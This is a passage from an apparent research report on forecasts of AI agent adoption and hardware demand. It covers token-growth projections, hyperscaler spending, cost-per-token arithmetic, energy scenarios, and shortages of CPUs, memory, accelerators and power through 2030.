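| Tokens per accelerator | 10,000 a second, or 316 billion a year | Measurable in a test, but varies with the model and the share of stored text |
| Utilisation | 50% | Operators know it but seldom disclose it |
| Accelerators per gigawatt | 550,000 | Well measured |
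| Cost per gigawatt | $42 billion | Roughly known; rises in a shortage |

Meeting the forecast takes 4.4 million accelerators, which need 8 gigawatts of power and cost about $340 billion, including their buildings and power supply. The cost per gigawatt comes from the middle scenario in McKinsey's *The cost of compute*, in which companies spend $5.2 trillion on 125 gigawatts of capacity.

The speed of 10,000 tokens a second is the most doubtful figure in this calculation. It follows from Hausfather's estimate of 150 watt-hours per instruction, or about 0.00005 watt-hours per token, and from the roughly 1.8 kilowatts that each accelerator in a modern rack draws. Chips can work that fast because most of the tokens he counted were stored text. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) assumes 0.0005 watt-hours per token, which is ten times as much and close to the figure for a chatbot. On that assumption, the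 same workers would need 44 million accelerators, 80 gigawatts of power and $3.4 trillion in spending.

So a forecaster who takes total tokens from an agent's logs and chip speed from a chatbot test will overestimate the hardware needed about tenfold. An error in adoption could not have as large an effect if the forecast assumes that 12% of workers use agents, because ten times that number would exceed the total number of workers. Utilisation also matters less. Always-on agents could improve it by working at night, but raising it from 50% to 75% would let the same chips do only 50% more work.

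The price of a gigawatt also varies more than the table shows. Google agreed in June 2026 to pay SpaceX about $920 million a month for some 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to The Tribune's *AI infrastructure struggling to keep pace with surging demand*. That is about $100,000 per GPU a year, or $55 billion a year for a gigawatt of modern racks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei put it much lower, at $10–15 billion a year, in his interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. SpaceX's price has to cover its profit and probably includes a premium for scarce chips.

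### Goldman Sachs's 120 quadrillion tokens

Goldman Sachs based its May 2026 forecast on agent use. Its analysts simulated agents doing common tasks, such as booking travel or handling a call to a service centre, and counted the tokens used. They expect monthly token use to grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, to 120 quadrillion, an average of 2.2-fold a year.

Simulation is a reasonable way to estimate tokens per task, but it can't show how often people will delegate those tasks to agents. Jim Schneider, the analyst responsible, loosely put an agent's token use at 10, 20 or 50 times that of a chatbot request. Gartner (2026) puts it at 5 to 30 times. Some of the simulated demand may never appear, since Goldman found that a real-time voice agent currently costs more than the person it would replace.

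Ordinary chat accounts for almost none of the forecast tokens. Goldman expects language models to receive 11 billion queries a day in 2030. If these were all simple chats of about 1,000 tokens, they would total a third of a quadrillion tokens a month, less than 0.3% of the forecast.

Goldman attributes 12-fold growth to consumer agents. If that multiple has the same starting point as the 24-fold total, businesses account for the other half, or 60 quadrillion tokens a month. If there are roughly one billion knowledge workers worldwide, the 12% whom Goldman expects to use agents in 2030 would be 120 million people, each using 500 million tokens a month. That is almost exactly the usage in the worked example above of eight large jobs a day. Hausfather used more than three times as much, so a programmer could easily use 500 million tokens a month. That amount seems high for a typical accountant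 or lawyer, unless always-on agents start many of the jobs themselves.

Goldman's starting point looks low. A 24-fold rise to 120 quadrillion tokens a month implies 5 quadrillion a month in 2026. Google alone reported 3.2 quadrillion in May, and the third-party estimate for China in February is about 5.4 quadrillion a month. Goldman may be leaving out some of these tokens, such as those in search summaries. If it isn't, 120 quadrillion would be only 14 times the combined total for Google and China, and token use would grow 1.9-fold a year. If Google kept up its recent 4.7-fold annual growth, it would reach 120 quadrillion by itself in autumn 2028.

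Goldman also expects token use in 2040 to be 55 times today's level, according to Wccftech's *Goldman Sachs Bets Big On Agentic AI Boom By 2040*. Growth would therefore drop abruptly after 2030, from 120% a year to about 9%. Even modest annual improvements in chips would then be enough to meet all the new demand without a larger fleet.

### Spending in 2026 and 2027

Hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres, are already spending as if demand will grow quickly. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect $720–740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. In January, the four companies were heading for about $640 billion. Amazon now plans about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145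 billion. Together they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

These totals include ordinary cloud servers and, in Amazon's case, spending on its other businesses. Higher prices also account for some of the increase. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* reports that Meta blamed an earlier rise in its forecast partly on component prices. It also reports that Oracle expects to spend $90–95 billion in its 2027 fiscal year.

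Amazon has promised to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Google has promised a significant increase, but neither has given a number. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion that year. In June, Goldman estimated $1.1 trillion, or $1.4 trillion in an optimistic case, while Wall Street expected about $920 billion, according to 财联社's *高盛：AI投资规模仍被低估 2030年Token消耗量或增长24倍* (2026). By September, Goldman expected $1.2 trillion in 2027 and $1.4 trillion in 2028, according to Al Bayan's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027*. Annual growth would fall from about 100% in 2026 to 54% in 2027 and 12% in 2028. Business Today's *AI agents are coming for every day tasks* gives Goldman's 2027 figure as $1.4 trillion, which matches June's optimistic case.

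Some of this money is committed whatever happens to agents. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have promised more than $3 trillion in future leases and purchases, some of it spread over decades, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Even so, 52% of fund managers in a November survey expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. The same five companies had just spent $230.4 billion in a quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in.

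### When costs fall faster than use grows

Goldman also says that chipmakers are cutting the cost per token by 60–70% a year, which is hard to reconcile with all this spending. After four years at that rate, a token would cost between 0.8% and 2.6% of what it costs today. Even with 24 times as many tokens, the total cost of serving them in 2030 would be only 0.2 to 0.6 times its 2026 level. When use grows 2.2 times a year, the total cost falls if the cost per token drops by more than 55% a year.

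Goldman presents the falling costs as good news for hyperscalers, because higher margins would give them more cash to invest. That cash could pay for more data centres, but it doesn't explain why hyperscalers would need them.

The calculation is a little unfair to Goldman because a chip bought in 2026 doesn't become cheaper when a better one comes out. If the old chips keep running at their original cost and only the additional tokens go to new ones, the total cost in 2030 is 1.9 to 2.6 times today's. But purchases of new chips, which are what matter to a chipmaker, still shrink by 11% a year if costs fall 60% and by 34% if they fall 70%.

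The table shows the total cost of serving tokens in 2030 as a multiple of the 2026 cost, assuming all tokens are served at the latest cost. The last column uses the top of Matsuoka's range for underlying growth in demand.

| Annual fall in cost per token | Tokens grow 2.2 times a year | Tokens grow 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 37% (Gartner) | 3.8 | 12.8 |
| 60% (Goldman Sachs) | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 70% (Goldman Sachs) | 0.2 | 0.7 |

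If costs fell more slowly, the forecast would be consistent with rising investment. Gartner expects the cost of running a model with a trillion weights to drop by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030. A 90% drop would be about 37% a year, and at that rate Goldman's token growth would nearly quadruple total serving costs. Gartner also expects token use to grow faster than the cost of running models falls.

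A power forecast points to a similar rate. McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies* projects that the power capacity needed for inference will grow 35% a year, from 20.9 gigawatts in 2025 to 93.3 in 2030. That fits Goldman's token growth if the power needed per token falls by 39% a year. Goldman's 60–70% may describe recent chip generations well but be too fast to last until 2030.

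Training could also keep spending up. Amodei, in a deliberately simplified example, assumed that half of an AI company's computing goes to training, and *Photons = Tokens* puts training at 30–40% of AI's electricity. Suppose training takes half of all computing spending today and spending on serving falls to 0.6 times its current level. For the total to double by 2030, training spending would have to grow 3.4-fold.

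That is well within recent trends for the largest models. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds that the computing used to train them has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Even if computing for training became 60% cheaper every year, the cost of the largest runs would still grow 1.6- to 2-fold a year. But a single run uses only about 2.5% of installed capacity while it is under way, so this growth may not carry over to training as a whole. To the extent that it does, hardware demand depends on competition between AI companies and only indirectly on when agents become widespread.

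The present shortage explains some of the spending in 2026 and 2027. Schneider said the industry had enough capacity for chatbots and was now installing what it had needed six months earlier. He expected the shortage to last 12 months or longer, with supply perhaps catching up in two years. Goldman's spending forecast is consistent with catching up, with very fast growth slowing to 12% in 2028, but a shortage that ends in 2028 can't justify building more in 2030.

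Larger models are a less convincing explanation. Just to keep total serving costs level, the average token would have to need 1.6 to 5 times as much computing as today, on top of all the improvements in chips. Agents' longer contexts raise the computing needed per token, but the shift to cheaper models and the large share of stored text lower it.

Use could grow faster than Goldman expects, as it has before. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. That alone would have sharply reduced electricity use at AI-focused data centres, but it rose 50% in 2025. If training's share stayed the same, the number of tasks, adjusted for difficulty, must have grown about 15-fold in a year.

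In Matsuoka's downside case, demand for memory bandwidth (the speed at which chips can fetch data) peaks around 2028 even though people keep using more tokens. He considers this at least as likely as his main case.

### Scenarios for 2030

McKinsey projects three cases for the AI data centre capacity added worldwide between 2025 and 2030: 78 gigawatts for $3.7 trillion, 125 gigawatts for $5.2 trillion, and 205 gigawatts for $7.9 trillion. In the middle case, 60% of the money goes to chips and other computing hardware, 25% to power and cooling, and 15% to land and construction.

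McKinsey names two main uncertainties, how much value companies get from AI and how much more efficient the technology becomes, but doesn't estimate the effect of either in gigawatts. It attributes the low case to supply problems, new technology and geopolitics. It also assumes that extra experimentation and training will largely cancel efficiency gains, even though it cites a claim by the Chinese company DeepSeek that its V3 model had cut inference costs about 36-fold compared with GPT-4o.

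The forecast depends heavily on that assumption. In a later article on AI workloads, McKinsey says that better efficiency, together with limits on permits and grid connections, could slow the growth of inference to 4–7% a year. Inference would then need 25–29 gigawatts in 2030, instead of the 93 in the main forecast. AI data centres as a whole would grow by about 45 gigawatts, far less than in McKinsey's lowest case. Even if agents become common by 2030, hardware demand could therefore be less than half the forecast.

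The International Energy Agency's scenarios separate the causes slightly better. IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, from 2025, has a Base Case in which all data centres use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. One gigawatt running for a whole year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours. By 2035 the cases diverge:

- **Lift-Off**, with faster AI adoption and fewer supply problems, exceeds 1,700 terawatt-hours, about 45% above the Base Case.
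- **High Efficiency** has the same demand for AI as the Base Case but reaches only 970, a saving of roughly 200.
- **Headwinds**, mainly the result of slower adoption, levels off at around 700.

Adoption and supply together change the result by about 500 terawatt-hours in either direction, while efficiency alone changes it by less than half as much. The efficiency range seems narrow, given that the agency reports tenfold annual gains per task.

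The agency's model starts from industry projections of server shipments and then infers what the servers will be used for, so agents aren't an input to these figures. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the agency, says that the level of investment and projected electricity use "implies surging growth in new modes, like AI agents". Simple text couldn't fill the data centres, since answering every conventional internet search with AI would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. Goldman Sachs' *A generational infrastructure buildout might hinge on AI agents* reached a similar conclusion from prices. At half a cent per query, 5 trillion searches a year would bring in only $25 billion.

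Citing the agency's power forecast as evidence that agents will become widespread would therefore be circular. The forecast shows how many servers the industry expects to ship, and agents are the best available explanation of how those servers would be used.

GlobalData is one of the few forecasters to include agents directly. *The AI Journey* describes its financial model, which combines business adoption, tokens per prompt and the falling cost of GPUs. The paper puts the investment required between 2025 and 2030 at $5 trillion. It warns that the figure could be lower if companies are slow to adopt agents, but doesn't estimate how much lower.

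Epoch AI extends existing trends. In its projection, total installed computing power grows 2.3-fold a year and AI's energy use 1.6-fold, which would put AI data centres at about 1.2% of the world's electricity use in 2030. In the energy agency's 2026 outlook, AI-focused data centres use 465 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to Enlit, or about 1.5% of world electricity demand. Epoch's growth rates don't include an estimate of agent use, so a delay in adoption would affect them only if investors reacted to it.

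Amodei's estimate is more than twice McKinsey's highest case. He told Patel that the industry was building 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and that the amount was roughly tripling each year. That would mean 30–40 gigawatts in 2027, 100 in 2028 and 300 in 2029, or about 450 over the four years. He was calculating in his head, and the tripling is an assumption about supply as much as demand.

His forecast for the first two years fits the spending plans reasonably well. At McKinsey's $42 billion per gigawatt, the 2027 buildout would cost $1.3–1.7 trillion, not far above the $1.2 trillion Goldman expects the hyperscalers to spend. But the 2028 buildout would cost $4.2 trillion, three times Goldman's forecast of their spending. Tripling could continue only if a gigawatt became much cheaper or other investors provided most of the money.

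| Forecast | Amount | Role of agents | Role of efficiency and supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 24 times the tokens, 2026–2030 | Nearly all of the growth | Falling costs could cancel the growth in spending |
| McKinsey | 78–205 GW added, 2025–2030 | Part of general AI demand, with no separate figure | Could cut growth to about 45 GW |
| IEA (2025) | 700–1,700 TWh in 2035, all data centres | Part of AI adoption, which accounts for most of the range together with supply | Efficiency alone saves about 200 TWh |
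| GlobalData | $5 trillion, 2025–2030 | Direct input; slow adoption lowers the total by an unstated amount | Cheaper GPUs are an input |
| Epoch AI | Computing power up 2.3 times a year | None | Past improvement continues |
| Amodei | About 450 GW built, 2026–2029 | None | Assumes supply can triple every year |

The energy agency's newest outlook, from November 2026, puts data centre capacity at 120 gigawatts today and projects another 120 by 2030, with three quarters of the addition for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. That is 90 gigawatts of new AI capacity, between McKinsey's low and middle cases. Capacity in gigawatts doesn't convert directly into energy use in terawatt-hours, because data centres don't run at full power all the time. The 485 terawatt-hours they used in 2025 equal an average draw of only 55 gigawatts.

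The IEA expects $4 trillion of further investment by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Goldman's total is $7.6 trillion for the six years from 2026 to 2031, according to Okaz's *غولدمان ساكس يحذر*. The yearly averages are closer. Goldman's is about $1.3 trillion, and the IEA's is $0.8 trillion if its figure includes 2026 or $1 trillion if it doesn't.

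Power planners have to choose among these numbers earlier than anyone else. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*, point out that new power plants and transmission lines take three to seven years, much longer than a data centre. A utility must therefore commit to new infrastructure before it knows how big a data centre will be, where it will be, or whether anyone will build it.

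For the next few years, supply probably matters more than any assumption about agents. The energy agency says that shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are holding down its forecast, and Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. If agents spread a year earlier than expected, companies could add little hardware before 2028, and the extra demand would mostly raise the price of existing hardware.

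## Which hardware runs short, and does that delay agents?

Memory is the scarcest hardware for AI agents in late 2026. CPUs ran short earlier in the year, and electrical power may become the tightest limit by 2028. These shortages probably delay heavy use of agents more than widespread use. By a rough estimate, the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run one or two billion agents that check an inbox every ten minutes, but only 50 to 100 million that write continuously.

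### CPUs

GPUs are fast at doing the same calculation on a lot of data at once, but an agent's tools take many small, varied steps, for example when they search files or run test programs. CPUs handle that kind of work better, so an agent's job passes back and forth between the two.

*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of an agent's running time its tools take. The team, from Georgia Tech and Intel, ran five agents on two machines with powerful CPUs. One machine had an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU and the other had a faster H200.

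| Agent's job | Work on the CPU | Share of running time, slower GPU | Share of running time, faster GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from 115 gigabytes of documents | Searching the documents | 81–83% | Up to 89% |
| Chemistry with large molecules | Computing molecular shapes | 85% | 88% |
| Answering questions from web pages | Summarising the pages | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Programming | Running code | 25–38% | Up to 65% |

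The fifth agent solved maths problems with a remote calculator and spent 77–88% of its time on the model.

The programming result shows how a faster GPU moves the bottleneck from the model to running code. Suppose a job takes 100 seconds, 38 for running code and 62 for the model. If a new GPU makes the model three times as fast, the job takes 59 seconds, and running code accounts for 65% of that. Even an infinitely fast GPU could then save only another 21 seconds.

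The highest shares for tools probably overstate the problem. The document search compared each question with every document, while many commercial services use a faster approximate search. The models had at most 32 billion weights. A larger model would take longer over each step, which would lower the tools' share. Two of the five authors work at Intel, which sells CPUs.

A tool's share of running time is also not the same as its share of the hardware. Suppose a GPU serves 50 agents at once, and each agent spends twice as long on tools as on the model. The GPU then needs 150 agents to stay busy, 100 of which are running tools at any moment. If each tool occupies one CPU core, every GPU needs 100 cores, or about one and a half CPUs like those in the study.

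Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, expects data centres to move in that direction. He told investors in April that data centres had gone from one CPU per eight GPUs to one per four, and were heading for equal numbers, according to Tech Times' *CPU Walkout Confirmed* (2026). The ratio is a rough measure because CPUs keep gaining cores. AMD's newest server CPU, Venice, can run about 512 threads (separate streams of work) at once, so one Venice might serve up to five GPUs in the example.

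Having too few CPU cores can slow agents considerably. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) cites a test in which raising the allocation from two cores to eight cut the delay 13-fold. The improvement probably exceeded the fourfold increase in cores because requests had been queuing for the original two.

Server CPUs became hard to buy early in 2026. In February, Intel warned some Chinese customers of waits of up to six months but predicted improvement from the second quarter, according to Evertiq's *Chinese customers face long waits for US-made server CPUs* (2026). But in May, Tech Times reported that waits for some Intel server CPUs were still up to six months, and that waits for AMD's had grown to 8–12 weeks from the usual one or two. Prices had risen by as much as 20% since March. By July, suppliers were pushing Chinese cloud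 companies into long-term commitments, according to Hsiao's *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (2026).

Supply had improved by the fourth quarter, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*. Cloud companies responded by ordering more memory for the servers that agents use, which added to the memory shortage.

CPU makers expect the demand to last. AMD raised its forecast for annual CPU market growth from 18% to 35%, which would make the market worth $120 billion by the end of the decade, according to Tom's Hardware's *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible*. If the market reaches $120 billion in 2030 at that rate, it is worth about $36 billion in 2026. Growth of 18% a year from there would bring it to only about $70 billion, so the revision adds about $50 billion to the 2030 forecast.

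Morgan Stanley's estimate is similar. According to TradingPedia, the bank expects agents to add $32.5–60 billion to the data-centre CPU market by 2030, on top of a base of more than $100 billion. Neither forecaster is neutral, since AMD sells CPUs and Morgan Stanley, whose clients trade shares, named AMD, Intel, Nvidia and Arm among the likely winners.

AMD's sales support the direction of these forecasts. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that AMD's server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses both more than doubled in the third quarter. Chief executive Lisa Su said personal and business agents were becoming "the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud". AMD expects server revenue to double in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Stock Surges After Hours As Q3 Sales Surge 45%*. That is far above the 35% growth it forecasts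 for the market, so AMD may be counting on higher prices or on customers switching from Intel, as well as on agents.

A shortage of CPUs can delay a data centre even if they make up little of its cost. Even $120 billion is only a tenth of what Goldman Sachs expects the hyperscalers to spend in 2027.

### Memory

Both the speed and the size of memory limit agents. Because a chip can generate tokens only as fast as its memory delivers data, Matsuoka compares AI hardware by the cost of moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes), regardless of which AI model is running. He assumes that chips achieve 50–62% of their rated memory speed.

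Larger models need more chips because the whole model normally has to fit in fast memory. GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion weights, needs about 750 gigabytes before it starts any task. That takes ten H100s or three of Nvidia's newer GB300s.

High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked DRAM chips, and ordinary computers and phones also use DRAM as their working memory. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, which dominate the market, have moved most of their production towards AI and servers. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Matsuoka. Hsiao (2026) reported in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* that by the third quarter, SK hynix's revenue was more than four times as high as a year earlier and its operating margin was 80%.

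DRAM prices are still rising, but more slowly. The market research firm TrendForce expects them to rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026 and 0–5% a quarter by late 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). If its quarterly forecasts hold, prices will be 8–31% higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier.

Buyers without long-term contracts may find memory even harder to get. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. TrendForce expects total output to keep growing through 2028, so the figure probably describes the supply left for other buyers after the makers serve their contract customers, rather than total output. Those contracts last three to five years and cover up to 70% of the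 makers' capacity, according to *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026).

New factories will add much supply only in 2027 and 2028. Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by years:

- BNP Paribas expects supply and demand to be close to balance by mid-2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix bet on long-term contracts*.
- TrendForce expects prices to level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from early 2028, or from late 2027 in its pessimistic case.
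- Micron expects supply to be tighter in its 2027 and 2028 financial years than in 2026.
- SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030.

According to Digitec's *Trendforce*, these forecasts differ in scope. TrendForce forecasts prices of ordinary DRAM, while the memory makers' forecasts cover the whole market, including high-bandwidth memory. Memory for accelerators could therefore stay scarce after laptop memory becomes cheaper. But falling prices in early 2028 would still be hard to reconcile with Micron's forecast.

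Memory makers also gain from talk of scarcity, which helps them in price negotiations. Jason Chen, chief executive of the computer maker Acer, accused them of hyping the shortage to protect their margins, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*. Acer buys memory, so he has the opposite interest.

### Accelerators and power

Accelerators are scarce partly because they need high-bandwidth memory, which was still in short supply in November, according to Hindustan Times' *AMD forecasts $17 billion fourth-quarter revenue*. In the April 2025 supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean expected this shortage and one of advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that joins a chip to its memory. He forecast that the two would limit growth in chip production to 1.65-fold a year until the end of 2027. After that, he expected a shortage of silicon wafers to slow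 growth to about 1.25-fold a year.

Rents roughly indicate how scarce accelerators are. Anthropic pays SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for a site with more than 200,000 of them, according to Matsuoka, or up to $75,000 a year for each. That is more for one year than Dean's estimate of the total cost of owning an H100 ($40,000) or the newer B200 ($50,000).

Export rules add to the delays. In autumn 2026, after the United States tightened its rules, Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping its AI servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Tom's Hardware. Companies there now need an export licence to receive their orders.

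Power takes the longest to add because new plants and transmission lines take three to seven years. Seevers and colleagues cite estimates that American data centres will be 45 gigawatts short of power by 2028 and will need 72 gigawatts of new capacity through 2030. The country will also need about 760,000 more power and grid workers by 2030, and about 207,000 of those jobs require three to four years of training. Substations and high-voltage cables also have long waiting times. Goldman Sachs, which published these figures, has a commercial interest in them because it offers investments in this kind of infrastructure. The power estimates date from January 2025.

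A shortage of one part can reduce demand for the others. Chinese cloud companies are cutting their planned purchases of storage drives for 2027, partly because they can't get enough GPUs to expand their servers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. TrendForce thinks a power shortage could slow data-centre construction in 2028 and reduce orders for memory.

With agents, a shortage of CPUs can also waste accelerators, because slower tools leave each waiting agent's stored context in fast memory for longer.

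### How many agents can today's chips run?

In *AI 2027*, the leading AI company uses 6% of its computing power in early 2027 to run 300,000 copies of its model, each writing 230 tokens a second. Dean got such figures by working out how many agents' stored contexts fit in memory, then dividing the memory's speed by the data needed for each token. He assumed a custom chip from 2027 and a model with 10 trillion weights.

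The same method works with current hardware, using Matsuoka's figures for GLM-5.2 and a rack of 72 GB300s:

1. Each GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the rack has 20.7 terabytes. The model takes 0.75. Reserving about 2 terabytes for other purposes, roughly the same share as Dean did, leaves 18 for the agents.
2. An agent with a context of 128,000 tokens needs about 20 gigabytes, if GLM-5.2 stores as much per token as the 70-billion-weight model that Ali and colleagues described. The rack therefore has room for 900 agents.
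3. To write one token for every agent, the chips must fetch the model and all the contexts, or 18.75 terabytes.
4. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second in theory and about 317 in practice. Each agent therefore writes about 17 tokens a second.

The number of chips in the world is less certain. Dean projected that by the end of 2026 they would have the computing power of 40 million H100s. His projection implied 14 gigawatts of new AI data centres in 2026, which fits Amodei's later estimate of 10–15. Dean counted each B200 as 2.5 H100s, so the total is the equivalent of about 16 million B200s, or 222,000 racks. If half of them do inference and the rest training, they could run about 100 million agents at once.

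The size of the stored context matters most. If each token took half as much memory, the same chips could run twice as many agents at the same speed. The estimate is too high because it also ignores the work of reading prompts, the use of some of the same chips for chatbots and search, and the smaller memory of older accelerators relative to their speed.

Most agents write only some of the time. An inbox agent that writes 500 tokens every ten minutes produces 72,000 a day, which takes 71 minutes at 17 tokens a second. Twenty such agents could share the capacity that one agent would need to write nonstop, so the chips could serve two billion of them, or one billion if the chips were busy only half the time. The limit could be several times higher, because an inbox agent needs much less context than 128,000 tokens.

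Today's chips could come close to running the 2.2 billion agents that IDC forecasts for 2030 if each agent used little computing power. A chip shortage is therefore unlikely to delay agents much by IDC's measure, but it could easily limit how much work they do. If each of the 120 million knowledge workers in Goldman Sachs' forecast kept one long-context agent writing nonstop, those agents would need more than all the chips now available for inference.

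### Why spending doesn't measure demand

When chips are short, supply determines how much work agents do. Suppose customers would use 150 units of computing at today's price, but only 100 exist. Providers can raise the price until customers cut their use by a third, or keep the price and limit each customer's use. Recorded use is 100 units either way, which understates demand at today's price. Hardware spending also understates it, because it leaves out the chips that companies wanted but couldn't buy.

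Rising prices distort the figures in the other direction, because companies spend more for the same hardware. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that capital expenditure at the big cloud companies would grow 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory's share rising from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. For every $100 they spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026, including $105 on things other than memory. In 2027 they would spend $297, including $95 on things other than memory, 9% less than the year before.

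The 68% is probably too high. The Business Times' *Memory titans test AI demand while bubble fears transfix markets* put memory at about a third of big technology companies' data-centre spending in October. Still, a large part of the growth in 2026 and 2027 reflects higher memory prices, so a doubling of capital expenditure doesn't mean that capacity for agents doubles.

The memory shortage delays agents less than it would if every buyer had to cut back equally, because AI companies can usually outbid makers of phones and laptops, whose customers are more sensitive to price. Smartphone production is shrinking as memory costs rise, and AMD is planning for PC shipments to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027.

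### Inflated orders

Shortages also make orders an unreliable measure of demand, because buyers ask for more than they need. Suppose three companies each need 100 memory chips, but the maker has only 200 and divides them in proportion to orders. If each company orders 100, each gets about 67. A company that orders 150 while the others order 100 gets about 86, so all three have a reason to exaggerate. If all three order 150, each gets about 67 again, but the maker now has orders for 450 chips when the companies need 300. If it expands its capacity to 450, a third of that capacity will be idle once the companies cancel the extra orders.

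Something similar happened after the pandemic. Buyers stocked up on memory during a shortage, and makers spent billions on new production lines, according to *I giganti delle memorie contro chi fa scorte* in Tom's Hardware Italia. When demand fell in late 2022, customers used up their stocks and stopped ordering. Memory sales fell by almost a third within months.

TrendForce's pessimistic case for 2027 works the same way. Server makers cut orders, companies throughout the supply chain run down their stocks, and prices start to fall in the fourth quarter, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫*. Unsold storage drives have already piled up in China.

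Memory prices don't show whether demand comes from real use or stockpiling, since both raise them. This weakens the claim by Billy Leung, an investment strategist at Global X Management, who told The Business Times that memory was "the best real-time read on AI demand" because nobody can fake its price.

Chip and memory makers question their customers' forecasts. Micron, Samsung and SK hynix have begun asking who will end up using the memory and whether the order reflects a real need, according to La Opinión's *¿Burbuja de pedidos en RAM?* (2026), which cites Nikkei Asia. An executive in the GPU and server business said some buyers over-order in times like these.

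AMD checks whether its customers can install the chips. When an analyst asked whether customers had the money and land for about 3 gigawatts of deployments planned for 2027, Su said AMD had a clear view of their land, power and buildings, according to Kovar. "We know where the GPUs are going," she said. These checks are a better safeguard than a customer's word, since a company is unlikely to prepare a building and a power supply for chips it doesn't want. But AMD can't tell from them whether people will use enough agents to keep the chips busy.

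Korea JoongAng Daily reports that memory makers' new contracts can also require customers to prepay 25–30% of the purchase cost. If a customer has paid $30 towards a $100 order, cancelling saves money only if the same memory costs less than $70 elsewhere. Goldman Sachs estimates that DRAM prices would have to be 32–51% below its forecasts for Samsung's customers to gain by cancelling, and 38–54% below for SK hynix's.

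A fall of that size is possible. The memory analyst Jim Handy warned that prices could return to their 2024 levels if hyperscalers cut their AI spending (Lee, 2026, *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse*). Prices would have to fall by almost half just to reverse their rise in early 2026. Even then, the contracts should protect some of the makers' revenue. Goldman estimates that if prices fell 60% below its forecasts and half the contract customers cancelled, the makers' revenue from ordinary DRAM in 2028 would still be about 50% higher than without the contracts.

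## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

Since early 2025, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve, and many have also underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Predictions that agents would change how companies work in 2025 were too early. Forecasts of hardware demand are harder to check because it is often unclear what they count. In the best-known earlier case, the industry greatly overestimated internet traffic in the late 1990s.

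### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

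| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Passed in spring 2026 |
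| Share of work that AI assists | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also misread low benchmark scores. When scores grow exponentially, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

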